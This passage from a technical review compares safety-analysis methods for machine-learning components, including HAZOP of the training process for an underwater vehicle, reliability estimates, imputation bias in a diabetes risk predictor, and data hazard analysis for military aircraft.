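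The network in the paper covers a few security threats at the two lower levels. It does not include the vehicle's hazards because Qi and colleagues found the system level too abstract to express as variables. Its probabilities are only illustrative, and experts would have to supply real ones. Qi and colleagues describe practical use as an open challenge.

### What a single worked example can support

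The docking study shows that engineers can describe the training process as HAZOP nodes and get entries that developers can act on. For example, "Users make mistake with labeling" directs developers to a specific task, while "incorrect interpretation of camera data" does not. Working through a real design also exposed difficulties, such as the link between levels, that an abstract description could have hidden.

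The study does not show that the list is complete, although HILLS is meant to cover all potential hazards. It also does not show whether a second team would produce similar entries, or whether experienced developers would have checked the labels anyway. The same people devised the guide words and chose the example, so the words may suit this vehicle better than others.

The causal links are also untested, because nobody deliberately mislabelled pictures of the cage, retrained the detector and sent the vehicle to dock. A simulator would make this fairly easy. The researchers could mislabel 1, 5 and 20 per cent of the cage pictures, and record both the detector's errors and the vehicle's path. If the path stayed smooth at 20 per cent, the team would know that other parts of the vehicle compensate for the error.

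Both studies are part of *SOLITUDE*, a University of Liverpool project that ran from 2020 to 2022 and was funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The project aimed to demonstrate its safety argument on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon, but the underwater results that Zhao and colleagues report come from a simulated BlueROV.

### Choosing X with a fault tree

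HILLS requires developers to keep reliability above X but gives no value for X. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to calculate one. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) expand that work with more experiments in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

Here the vehicle's mission is to inspect underwater equipment, such as oil pipelines and power cables, and then dock. The analysis has four steps:

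1. The team states what a safe and successful mission requires. The vehicle must not miss an important object, collide with anything or come too close to the equipment, and it must dock safely.
2. The team uses HAZOP to find deviations, causes and consequences.
3. It turns each path from a cause to a consequence into a chain of events. One chain in the study runs from misclassification of an object, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance.
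4. It joins the chains into a fault tree, a diagram in which "and" and "or" gates show how smaller failures combine into a larger one.

The team needs the third step because one deviation in a HAZOP can have several causes and consequences, which makes it hard to turn a worksheet directly into a tree.

With a tree, the team can work backwards from a tolerable risk. Suppose the operator accepts losing the safe distance in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pipe, and this happens only if the detector misclassifies the pipe and the acoustic guidance also fails. If the guidance fails in one encounter in 100, the detector may be wrong in

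0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01

or 1 per cent of encounters, so X is 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the division assumes that the two failures are independent. If one condition tends to disable both, the detector has to do better than this.

Dong and colleagues do not calculate a target for their vehicle, because nobody has agreed on a tolerable risk. They suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers and the operators of remotely controlled robots, but find too little data on how often either has accidents, and urge the industry to start collecting it. In slides about the work, Zhao adds that the HAZOP, the event chains and the fault tree depend heavily on engineering experience. ISO's *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), a standard on the risk and reliability of these machines, covers sensors, communication devices and other parts that affect the vehicle's "digital mission". Its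 scope statement does not mention training data.

### Estimating how often the detector is wrong

Once a team has a target, it has to find out whether the trained component meets it. Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability that the model will misclassify the next input it receives. They divide all possible inputs into m small groups, called cells, and calculate

λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ

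Here Op₁ is the probability that the next input falls in the first cell, and λ₁ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. Burton's failure rate, by contrast, counts every tested input equally.

In an invented case with two cells, 90 per cent of the pictures show clear water, and the model gets 1 per cent of those wrong. The other 10 per cent show murky water, and the model gets 20 per cent of those wrong. The estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, or 2.9 per cent. A plain average of the two error rates would give 10.5 per cent.

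Real cells are far smaller. Each contains one picture and slight variations of it, similar enough that they should all have the same correct label. The researchers estimate a cell's error rate by generating random variations and counting how many the model misclassifies. They cannot examine every cell, because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so they compress each picture to eight numbers, use these to estimate how common that kind of picture is, and test a random sample of cells.

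The first test of the method used simple points in a square, with 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gave an error rate of 0.30 per cent, while weighting the cells by how common their inputs were gave 0.49 per cent. The weighted figure was higher because inputs were most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

The next table covers two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses images with small changes calculated to cause mistakes.

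| Pictures and training | Error on test pictures | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small colour photographs, normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, no model is best on both measures. The normally trained model does better on the original test pictures, but it often makes mistakes when they are changed slightly. Which model is safer depends on whether such changes will appear in the camera's pictures during use. The method assumes that all variations within a cell are equally likely, but drifting silt or a failing lamp may make some more likely than others.

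On a medical risk model with only 11 inputs, the estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the calculation but not the assumption that the chosen data resemble real use.

### What the estimate can miss

For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues plot the estimates as curves and give no final number. They report that adversarial training made the detector more robust, but its scores for individual objects are less encouraging. The table gives these scores as average precision on test pictures, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or raises false alarms.

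| Object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Floating ball | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gas canister | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Gas tank | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Oil barrel | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Docking cage | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The docking cage has by far the largest drop, and the vehicle has to find it at the end of every mission. A team that looked only at the overall estimate could accept a detector that had become worse at finding the cage. On a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the score for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training may harm reliability in such cases.

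The estimate also covers only classification when an object first comes into view, leaving location, timing and tracking for later studies. It would not capture a model that classifies the cage correctly in the first image but loses it in the next thirty.

The calculation can miss labelling faults. A cell's correct answer comes from the labelled picture inside it, so if the cage is mislabelled as a gas tank, the model is scored as correct for answering "gas tank". In the version for simple data, if a cell has no labelled picture, the model's most frequent answer there is treated as correct, so a model that is consistently wrong in that cell would appear almost perfect.

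Gaps in the data cause a similar problem. Dong and colleagues suggest that a team could use the detector's training set to estimate how common each kind of picture is. In the two-cell example, suppose murky water makes up 10 per cent of real dives but only 1 per cent of the training pictures. The estimate becomes 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0119, or about 1.2 per cent, when the true rate is 2.9 per cent. The shortage of murky pictures would help make the detector weak in murky water and also make the estimate too low.

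Dong and colleagues acknowledge that training sets often differ from real use, since developers tend to collect similar numbers of pictures of each object. They propose correcting the proportions with records from earlier missions, expert knowledge or simulation, and updating them while the vehicle operates. Pictures used for this correction don't need labels, so a team could record ordinary dives and count the murky pictures before trusting the estimate.

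## A diabetes risk predictor: from missing patient data to clinical harm

People with type 2 diabetes often develop other conditions, such as high blood pressure (hypertension), which raises their risk of a heart attack or stroke. Researchers at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary trained a machine-learning component to predict such conditions. Their slides, *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor* (Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues), present it as an "independent second opinion" for the doctor.

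*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) applied HAZOP guide words to the training data for a diabetes risk predictor. Philippa Ryan Conmy had also worked on the underwater study. The predictor's developers had to use whatever clinics had recorded, whereas the underwater team could arrange to photograph a dock from below.

The program uses a patient's most recent data to report a high or low risk of hypertension over a period such as the next six months, with an explanation. The doctor also talks to the patient, then decides whether to treat. The program does not recommend a treatment.

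### What the records leave out

The data come from Connected Bradford, a database of health records from in and around Bradford, England. The team used more than 42,000 rows, each describing one visit, with over 14,000 kinds of entry. It kept the 20 most frequent kinds of entry relevant to diabetes, called features. Even for these features, more than half the values were typically missing, because clinics record different things and some patients miss appointments.

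Some data problems are harder to see than an empty cell. Long-standing patients contribute many rows and new patients only a few. Whole age or ethnic groups may be missing. A simple check will catch a negative body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), but not a 27 that should have been 37.

Missing data can also be informative. The team's clinical expert pointed out that a patient may miss a test because of another illness, but according to the slides, the cause "could just be poor record keeping". The developers did not try to infer the reasons, since a wrong guess would add more uncertainty.

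Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data*, trained the hypertension model by labelling patients as high risk if their blood pressure averaged more than 140 over 90 across seven days. Such a patient may already have hypertension, so the model may be learning to recognise a present condition while the doctor reads its output as a forecast. Asking the sneak-label question of what the output actually estimates would expose this.

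### Filling the gaps

Many models cannot train on a row with an empty cell, so developers fill it with an estimate. This is called imputation, and the York papers discuss three main ways to do it:

- **Column average.** If the recorded BMIs average 30, a patient whose true BMI is 42 gets 30.
- **Nearest neighbours.** The program finds the patients whose other values are most similar and averages their BMIs.
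- **Bag imputation.** The program trains many decision trees on different random samples of the records. Each tree predicts BMI from the other features, and the program combines their answers.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues chose bag imputation because they expected it to introduce less bias than filling in an average. But its decision trees can learn only from patients with a recorded BMI. If clinics mostly weighed patients who looked heavy, the trees could overestimate everyone else's BMI.

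The 2023 safety paper gives no performance figures and does not compare the methods. Ozturk and colleagues give performance figures for the hypertension model, although they describe filling in missing values with column averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 86.67% | 0.130 |
| Neural network | 95.00% | −0.003 |
| Random forest | 95.04% | 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 95.00% | −0.001 |
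| All four combined | 95.25% | 0.218 |

Kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The random forest had a kappa of zero, as would a model that gave every patient the same answer. If 4.96 per cent of the patients were high risk, a program that always answered "low risk" would also be 95.04 per cent accurate.

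Ozturk and colleagues do not give the class sizes, but on that assumption we can estimate the combined model's errors from its two scores. Among 10,000 patients, 496 would be high risk. The model would flag about 124, 72 of them correctly, and miss the other 424 high-risk patients. It would find about one high-risk patient in seven, despite an accuracy above 95 per cent.

### Correcting for rare cases

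Imbalance between the two classes is a likely reason for such results. *Balancing Acts* (Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) tested three remedies on a related model that predicts heart attacks, using records of 69,075 people with diabetes. Class weighting makes mistakes on the rare class count for more during training. Oversampling duplicates records from the rare class, and undersampling discards records from the common one.

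| Remedy (combined model) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.92% | 0.922 |
| Class weighting | 99.48% | 0.956 |
| Oversampling | 98.54% | 0.928 |
| Undersampling | 95.68% | 0.939 |

F1 is twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. It ignores correct "no" answers, so a large healthy majority cannot inflate it. Class weighting had the best accuracy and F1, and roughly halved the errors. Undersampling had the lowest accuracy but the second-best F1, so the choice of measure affects which remedy looks harmful.

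The published accounts of this experiment disagree. The 2024 paper says that 90 per cent of the patients had a record of a heart attack and that the team duplicated patients without one. *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, a doctoral thesis (Ozturk, 2025), reports the same scores but says that only 10 per cent had a heart attack. If the thesis is right about the proportions and the paper is right about which patients were duplicated, oversampling made the imbalance worse. The paper also says that the team filled in missing values with bagged trees, while the thesis says it used nearest neighbours. Neither gives scores for separate groups of patients.

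### From a missing BMI to an untreated patient

For the safety analysis, Ryan Conmy and colleagues treated the training data as a flow into the training process and applied the usual guide words to it. "More" meant that one kind of patient was over-represented, and "less" that there were too few examples. "Early" meant that a value was out of date by the time the condition appeared. They found no meaning for "as well as". However, they also noticed that some features, recorded alongside the causes of hypertension, may be results of it, and "as well as" could have covered this problem.

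The team could not analyse all 14,000 features, so they first trained a model on the imputed data and then focused on BMI, the feature it relied on most. However, heavy imputation can distort a feature so much that the model hardly uses it. The safety analysis then leaves out that feature because of the fault the team is trying to find.

Here is the worksheet row on missing BMI values, slightly reworded.

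| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guide word | Part of |
| Deviation | BMI is missing from some of the training samples |
| Cause | Clinics do not record BMI consistently |
| Effect | The imputation method biases the model, which performs poorly for patients with high or low BMI |
| Mitigation | Use bag imputation to reduce bias; recommend that clinics collect BMI in future; show the doctor similar example patients; discuss with the patient |

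The row does not spell out how the harm comes about, but a plausible sequence is:

1. Clinics fail to record the BMI of many heavy patients, some of whom have hypertension.
2. Imputation gives these patients values closer to the average.
3. The model learns too weak a link between high BMI and hypertension.
4. A new patient with a BMI of 42 arrives, and the model reports a low risk.
5. The doctor accepts the answer and prescribes nothing, and the untreated patient later has a heart attack or stroke.

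The study identifies two hazards, both of which include the doctor's decision: a patient goes without treatment they need, or receives treatment they do not need. Side effects of unnecessary treatment range from dizziness to angio-oedema, a dangerous swelling. The team judged it infeasible to calculate the probability of a wrong prediction for each patient, so it looked for ways to reduce the risk at every stage.

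Readers should check the other rows before reusing them, because the row on an over-represented ethnic group has its cause and effect in the wrong columns. The intended meaning is probably that a training set dominated by a group with a genetic disposition to hypertension leads the model to over-diagnose everyone else.

### When a better average hides a worse result

The paper mainly argues that developers who repair data to maximise a performance score may add a bias without noticing. In an example with invented numbers, a new imputation method changes the results for 1,000 patients as follows.

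| Patients | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with good records | 680 (85%) | 736 (92%) |
| 200 with sparse records | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |
| All 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 866 (86.6%) |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would adopt the method. The worksheet row on BMI gives a reason to score patients with high and low BMI separately, and records how an error could affect them. But a developer who routinely tested each data slice could find the same drop without a HAZOP. The safety analysis helps most in choosing the slices and deciding which errors matter.

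Deleting data can have a similar effect. For the heart-attack model, Ozturk removed patients without regular yearly records to ensure continuity. This makes the table more complete but removes people who often miss appointments, including some too ill to attend, from both the training and test data. A team could have caught this by applying the guide word "no" to the filtered data and asking which patients were now absent.

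### Evidence that imputation adds bias

Ryan Conmy and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy for patients with high or low BMI, so the effect in their worksheet remains a prediction. A follow-up from the York group, *Does Not Impute!* (2025), varied the share of missing values in one feature at a time. Ozturk's thesis reproduces the results, some of which appear below as percentage accuracy.

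| Values missing | BMI | HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | Creatinine (kidney function) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| 10% | 89.9 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| 40% | 66.5 | 69.8 | 82.2 |
| 80% | 56.3 | 64.5 | 66.1 |

Missing data degrades the model's performance much more for some features than for others, so a single limit on missing data for every feature would be a poor safeguard.

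Accuracy fell surprisingly far, from 91.5 to 74.5 per cent, when 20 per cent of BMI values were missing. If the gaps had affected only the patients without a BMI, the other 80 per cent would still have contributed 0.8 × 91.5 = 73.2 points, and the model would have been right for only 6.5 per cent of the patients with missing values. More probably, the gaps also made the model worse for patients with complete records, as could happen if the team retrained it on the damaged column.

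These results show that missing data reduce average accuracy. They include no comparison of imputation methods or patient groups, so they cannot show whether repairing the data introduces bias.

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in an independent study, *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, which compared imputation methods in simulations and in MIMIC-III, a widely used set of hospital records. Methods with similar overall performance affected marginalised groups differently. In some cases, changing the method reversed which group the model served better.

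They also found that filling each group's gaps from that group's own data can make matters worse, even though it sounds fairer. For example, if doctors test only the sickest members of a group, its recorded average will be too high, and every untested member will receive that inflated value. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the recorded data alone which of two common methods is better, because that depends on why the values are missing. They recommend trying several methods and comparing the final predictions for each group.

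Missing data can also affect some groups of patients more than others. In a study described by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers simulated different amounts of missing data in real health records. Models' predictions of hypertension and diabetes worsened more for Black patients than for white patients.

The York team was therefore right to treat imputation as a possible source of harm. But Jeanselme and colleagues found the problem by measuring errors in each group, without a HAZOP, so their study does not support the claim that only a safety analysis would reveal it.

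### The clinician as a safeguard

All six rows in the published extract list the conversation with the patient as a mitigation. This is sensible for a missing BMI, since the doctor can see and weigh the patient. It is weaker when an ethnic group is absent from the training data, because the doctor cannot discover that gap from the patient.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues therefore propose showing the doctor similar patients from the training data. If the closest matches look very different from the patient, the doctor has a reason to distrust the prediction. Confidentiality prevents the team from showing raw records, and anonymising them may remove the details that make the comparison useful. The team did not test any of these displays with doctors.

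The doctor also needs to know how informative each answer is. In the reconstruction of the hypertension model above, a patient has a 5.0 per cent chance of being high risk before the model runs. An answer of "high risk" raises this to about 58 per cent, while "low risk" lowers it only to 4.3 per cent. Without a warning that a "low risk" answer is barely informative, a doctor who had meant to investigate might feel reassured and decide not to.

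Ozturk warns that a model can give an understandable explanation for a wrong output, and regards explanations as a supportive measure, not a complete mitigation. Explanations can also be hard to interpret, as with the heart-attack model. The 2024 paper lists Pakistani ethnicity among the features that most increased predicted risk, but the thesis finds no strong evidence that ethnicity had a strong effect.

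The thesis also carries out a new safety analysis for this model, using SHARD, the software variant of HAZOP. It lists improper imputation as a cause of false alarms but not of missed patients, although replacing a dangerously high value with an average could clearly hide a risk. And it keeps the usual threshold, which flags a patient when the predicted risk exceeds 50 per cent. If p is an accurate estimate of the risk, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

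p = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

A threshold of 50 per cent makes sense only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a missed case does nine times as much harm, the predictor should alert the doctor to any patient whose risk exceeds 10 per cent.

Another option is to withhold doubtful estimates. *SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) does this for missing laboratory values such as HbA1c. The system estimates each value from the patient's other visits and from similar visits by other patients, then gives the estimate a risk score. The score is higher if the estimate changes when the system randomly drops some of the links to those visits, or if there were few links to begin with.

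The system compares each score with the scores of past estimates that turned out to be unacceptably wrong, and converts it into a p-value. A small p-value is evidence that the new estimate is safe. With m estimates and a permitted error share α, the system sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

kth p-value ≤ k × α ÷ m

The system releases the first k estimates. For example, if the five p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 and α is 10 per cent, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the system releases the first three estimates and withholds the other two.

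Under the method's assumptions, this keeps the expected share of unacceptable errors among the released values at or below α, but the limit applies to all patients together. Suppose the system releases 900 values for patients with good records, 45 of them badly wrong, and 100 values for patients with sparse records, 50 of them badly wrong. The overall error share is 9.5 per cent, which is within the limit, even though half the values for patients with sparse records are badly wrong. The penalty for having few links should keep many of these estimates from being released, but then the patients with the sparsest records get the least help, and a clinic would have to order the missing test for them.

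## Military aircraft and weapons: analysing the data set before it is collected

Unlike the developers of the diabetes predictor, an army that wants a trained component for a helicopter often has to film its own data, so it can decide in advance what to film. Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert argue in the Journal of System Safety that the safety analysis should come before the filming. For each attribute of the planned data, analysts ask what harm could follow if it were absent or wrong. The developers then prioritise collecting the attributes that matter most for safety.

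The US Army's aviation and missile research centre funded the work, but the article carries a disclaimer that it does not give the centre's official position. The article describes a process and illustrates it with one table, but doesn't report a trial. It includes a request for other safety engineers to suggest additions.

### Why aircraft software needs a check on its data

US aviation rules require equipment to work as intended "under all foreseeable operating conditions". For conventional software, developers provide evidence of this by tracing each requirement through more detailed requirements to the code and its tests. A trained component has no such detailed requirements. Carter and colleagues would compensate by adding "data assurance", to show that the data are correct, complete and representative of the operating domain, and "learning assurance", to show that the model generalises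 from those data. The hazard analysis is part of data assurance.

Correcting the data set late is expensive because developers may have to re-examine the data requirements, the aircraft's safety requirements and the definition of the operating domain, then revise the tests.

### What goes into the analysis

The article uses failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with a single item, lists the ways it can fail, and works out what each failure does to the next level up. Here the items are attributes and sources of data. The analysts start from three inputs:

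- **The functional hazard assessment**, which lists what could go wrong with each function of the system and how serious that would be.
- **The data requirements.**
- **The plan for data sources**, which may explain which data the developers need and why.

The order of steps is slightly circular because the article places the analysis before anyone identifies data sources, yet lists the source plan as an input. A team would probably have to draft the plan, analyse it and then revise it.

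The article's example table comes from the CV-HAZOP checklist. Each row of that checklist ends with the consequence for a vision program. Carter and colleagues say a team would need to add the expected effect on the model and, if data allow, a probability.

As an invented example that goes as far as the aircraft, suppose the army wants a camera that warns helicopter pilots of power lines.

| Attribute of the pictures | If it is absent or wrong | Possible effect in flight | Priority |
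|---|---|---|---|
| Wires with no pylon in view | The model learns to look for pylons and misses bare spans of wire | The pilot gets no warning and may hit the wire | First |
| Recorded distance to the wire | The model reports wires as farther away than they are | The pilot turns too late | First |
| Fences and railway tracks | The model takes them for wires | Repeated false alarms lead pilots to ignore the warning | Second |
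| Pylons in different colours | Probably little | None expected | Last |

A film crew with 100 flying hours might follow major power lines and take thousands of pictures of pylons. With this table, the crew would spend its first hours in valleys where wires cross between pylons hidden by trees.

What the name "data hazard analysis" calls a hazard is a training inadequacy, such as the missing pictures of bare spans.

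At this stage there is no trained model to examine, unlike in the diabetes study, so engineers have to guess which attributes will matter. A model may come to rely on one that nobody listed, like the snow behind the bears. Carter and colleagues therefore pair the analysis with statistical checks after collection, including some that measure which features a model uses.

### What happens to the gaps

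Once the data exist, the developers check whether they cover every serious effect in the analysis. If any are missing, the developers can create synthetic data or write a new requirement for another part of the system. For the bare spans, they could draw wires into photographs of empty valleys, or require the helicopter to carry a map of known wires.

The developers record any remaining gaps and report them to the certification authority, which can then at least restrict where the helicopter flies. But Carter and colleagues don't say how serious a gap must be to prevent approval, and the authority won't hear about a gap the analysts never thought of.

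### The US Navy's approach: giving the model less control

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) starts from the function that the model performs. The Navy office responsible for the safety of weapons and explosives funded the work because it had no guidance on analysing learned functions.

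The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts safety-related software by how much control it has. Category 1 is autonomous, category 2 is semi-autonomous, and category 3 has independent safeguards against its errors. The category and the severity of the possible harm determine how much checking the software needs. If a failure could be catastrophic, software in categories 1 and 2 needs the most thorough checking, which includes analysing the code.

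One such analysis tests whether each condition in a decision can change the result. For the rule "if the altitude is low and the wheels are up, sound the alarm", testers vary the altitude and the wheels separately. A typical neural network does much the same arithmetic for every input, so tests can run all its code without revealing what it has learned. The Navy authors conclude that developers probably could not complete the required checks on a trained function in category 1 or 2. They recommend reducing the function's control until it falls into category 3.

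The example is a fictional system in which two identical robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks, then walk to a single recipient and deliver hazardous packages at the same moment. Satellite navigation guides them until they are close, when a neural network that reads colour and infrared images takes over. Some bystanders look very like the recipient from the side, and giving a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The technology is based on research at several naval commands, and the story can easily be read as one about weapons and a target.

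To bring the network into category 3, the designers would need an independent way to catch its mistakes, such as a person who confirms the recipient. The second robot would be a poor safeguard because, if both robots carry the same network, a gap in its training data could make both choose the same bystander.

Even with an effective safeguard, the developers still need a data analysis to find out which pictures were missing.

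### Measuring how well a training set fits

A separate paper, *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (Nagy, 2021), proposes two measures of a training set. Both depend on sorting attributes by importance. Primary attributes are those the model should normally receive, and secondary attributes are a back-up for when a sensor fails, a link drops or a source has no data to send.

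One measure, Source to Attribute Ratios (StAR-n), uses two fractions for each class of object:

σ = primary attributes ÷ all attributes

δ = primary samples ÷ all samples

We take a primary sample to be one that shows the primary attributes. Suppose the helicopter's developers list ten attributes of a power line and call four of them primary, including the pylon. Of 10,000 training pictures, 7,000 show all four. Then σ = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 and δ = 7,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.7.

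The team plots this pair on a grid that it has already divided into green, yellow and red zones. For a class in the green zone, the team must present evidence about the data and the model's success rate. In the yellow zone, the team must also explain how the model will handle the unexpected, and in the red zone, how someone will supervise the model. Nagy tried this on a mock military program with 15,000 simulations, 17 attributes and five classes. Two classes fell in the green zone, two in the yellow and one in the red.

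The zones determine how much justification a developer must provide, but they don't predict an error rate. The ratios also depend on how the team counts attributes. Nagy warns against counting the two corners of a smiling mouth as separate attributes, because they move together.

Nagy's premise that primary samples should outnumber secondary ones is a more serious problem for rare cases. A set with 9,900 primary pictures would satisfy it (δ = 0.99) but leave only 100 pictures for hidden pylons and every other difficulty.

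Nagy's other measure, the Training Set Alignment Test (TSAT), compares how the attributes rank by importance in operation with how they rank by frequency in the data. He recommends rejecting any training set that scores below 50 per cent. Because the test uses ranks, it can miss large differences in frequency. For example, pylons rank above bare spans whether the picture counts are 5,000 and 4,900 or 9,000 and 50.

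Carter and colleagues include both measures among the possible checks after data collection. Neither would reveal that the bare spans were missing unless someone had listed bare spans as an attribute.

### Guide words for the properties of data

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, publishes guidance on safety-related data, from nautical charts to training images. The latest edition, *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), lists 24 properties that data may need, such as completeness and timeliness. A hazard typically arises when the data lose one of these properties. To conform to the guidance, a team must analyse the key properties for failures that lead to safety risks.

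The SCSC's 2025 edition has a table of HAZOP guide words for 23 of the properties. The 2026 edition describes the process as substantially unchanged, but adds "clarity", for existing data that the people who need them may not know about or be able to find.

| Property | Meaning | Guide words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing is missing or lost | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, insufficient |
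| Timeliness | The data are as up to date as required | Loss, partial loss |
| Fidelity | The data match the real thing they represent | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late |
| "Goldilocks" | There is neither too much data nor too little | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, too early, too late, too much, too little, spurious |

The HILLS guide words for the underwater vehicle apply to tasks such as labelling, whereas these apply to the data themselves, whoever produced them.

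The 2025 edition describes an accident that shows why completeness matters. In March 2017 an Irish rescue helicopter hit the western end of Black Rock, an island off the Irish coast, killing all four crew members. The helicopter had a system that warns of nearby ground, but its databases included neither the island's terrain nor its lighthouse. This gap was a "partial loss of completeness", although no trained component was involved. The SCSC's account relies on a preliminary report, and the warning system was not meant for navigation, so the missing data may not have been the main cause.

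The guide words have not always worked. A HAZOP team used them in 2020, and its facilitator realised that the team had missed several failures. It had not considered system overload, or what would happen if the system kept rejecting bad data for a long time. SCSC (2022) added the Goldilocks property and the guide word "insufficient" to deal with problems in communication between systems.

The 2025 edition also helps a team decide how much effort a data set deserves. The team combines the severity of the harm with a likelihood of high, medium or low. It rates likelihood on up to five characteristics, such as how directly an error leads to an accident and how much the system depends on the data, and takes the lowest valid rating. Missing pictures of bare spans could lead directly to a crash, which suggests "high". But pilots also watch for wires, so someone could argue that the helicopter depends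 on the data only indirectly, which would lower the rating to "medium". The lower rating relies on pilots seeing thin wires, although the army presumably wants the detector because they often don't.

### A failure-mode table for each training step

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), adapt a method that manufacturers use to find weak points in a production process. Most of the authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They divide machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and describe 37 possible failures. The table gives shortened versions of a few.

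| Step | Possible failure | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request omits data that the model needs | Define the problem and goals clearly |
| Collect data | The data are incomplete | Sample varied scenes, including rare events |
| Validate data | Anomalies go undetected | Check automatically for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
| Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Follow standard cleaning procedures |
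| Validate model | The test set does not represent real use | Test with real-world data |

The accompanying template is free to download, and each team adapts it to its own model. Its columns include guide words such as "missing" and "too little", the effect on the larger system, and a score:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Many versions of FMEA score each factor from 1 to 10, with a high detection score meaning that the failure is hard to notice. The team might give the missing bare spans 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detection, which multiply to 450. An independent test set that includes bare spans could reduce the detection score to 3 and the product to 150, but the helicopter would be no safer until someone acted on the test results.

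Multiplying the scores can also give very different failures the same total. A fatal but rare failure scored 10 × 2 × 5 gets 100, and so does a much milder and more common one scored 4 × 5 × 5.

Some of the mitigations don't match their failures. For poorly chosen or designed input features, Schmitt and colleagues recommend documenting the transformations applied to the data, which helps someone find the mistake later but doesn't prevent it. They suggest using the template as a checklist, so a team could tick off this mitigation and still have the original problem. Labelling also has no step of its own, although HILLS treats it as one of the main places where training faults begin.

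Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work. Their paper gives examples of failures and remedies from self-driving vehicles, but doesn't show that the template helps a team find more faults.

### One data fault under both methods

Suppose the film crews found power lines by looking for pylons, so the helicopter's training pictures include no bare spans. A guide-word study and the ML FMEA would produce different entries.

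| | Data guide word | ML FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Partial loss" of completeness | The data request is incomplete |
| Possible entry | There are no pictures of wires without pylons, so the model misses bare spans and the pilot gets no warning | The request said only "power lines", so crews filmed where pylons made them easy to find |
| Action | Film bare spans | Have pilots help to rewrite the request |
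| Question that may remain | Why are the pictures missing? | Which pictures are missing? |

The guide word leads more directly to the missing situation, but only if someone on the team knows that wires often cross valleys with no pylon in sight. A pilot would probably know this, but a software developer might not. The team also has to work through the 132 combinations of property and guide word in the 2025 table. Many of these, such as "too late" for the deletion of old data, have little to do with what a camera can see.

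The failure-mode table shows more clearly how the gap could go unnoticed until the helicopter flies. The automatic checks at the "validate data" step would pass, because every picture is intact and in the right format. The model would then do well in testing if the test pictures came from the same flights as the training pictures. Seeing this gives the team a reason to order test pictures from a different crew, with instructions to include wires that are hard to find.

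Filming bare spans corrects only this data set. If nobody changes how the developers write requests, the next one may ask for "radio masts" and produce thousands of pictures of masts, with hardly any of the thin cables that hold them up.

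## What the methods share: tracing one hazard back to the training data

A team can find the same gap in the helicopter's pictures with either a guide-word study or a failure-mode table, though each starts from a different place. The other methods also differ mainly in where the team starts and how close it gets to the training data.

| Method | What the team examines | Prompts | Reach towards the data | Result |
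|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneak analysis, carried over to trained components | Routes from features, dates and labels to the output | Clue questions | Examples and labels | Suspected shortcuts to test |
| CV-HAZOP | The path of light from scene to algorithm | 17 guide words, 52 parameters | Test images, and training images if the team chooses | Checklist of difficult conditions |
| Molloy and McDermid's HAZOP | What the car perceives | Ten guide words | Stops at wrong interpretation of camera data | Hazards and safety requirements |
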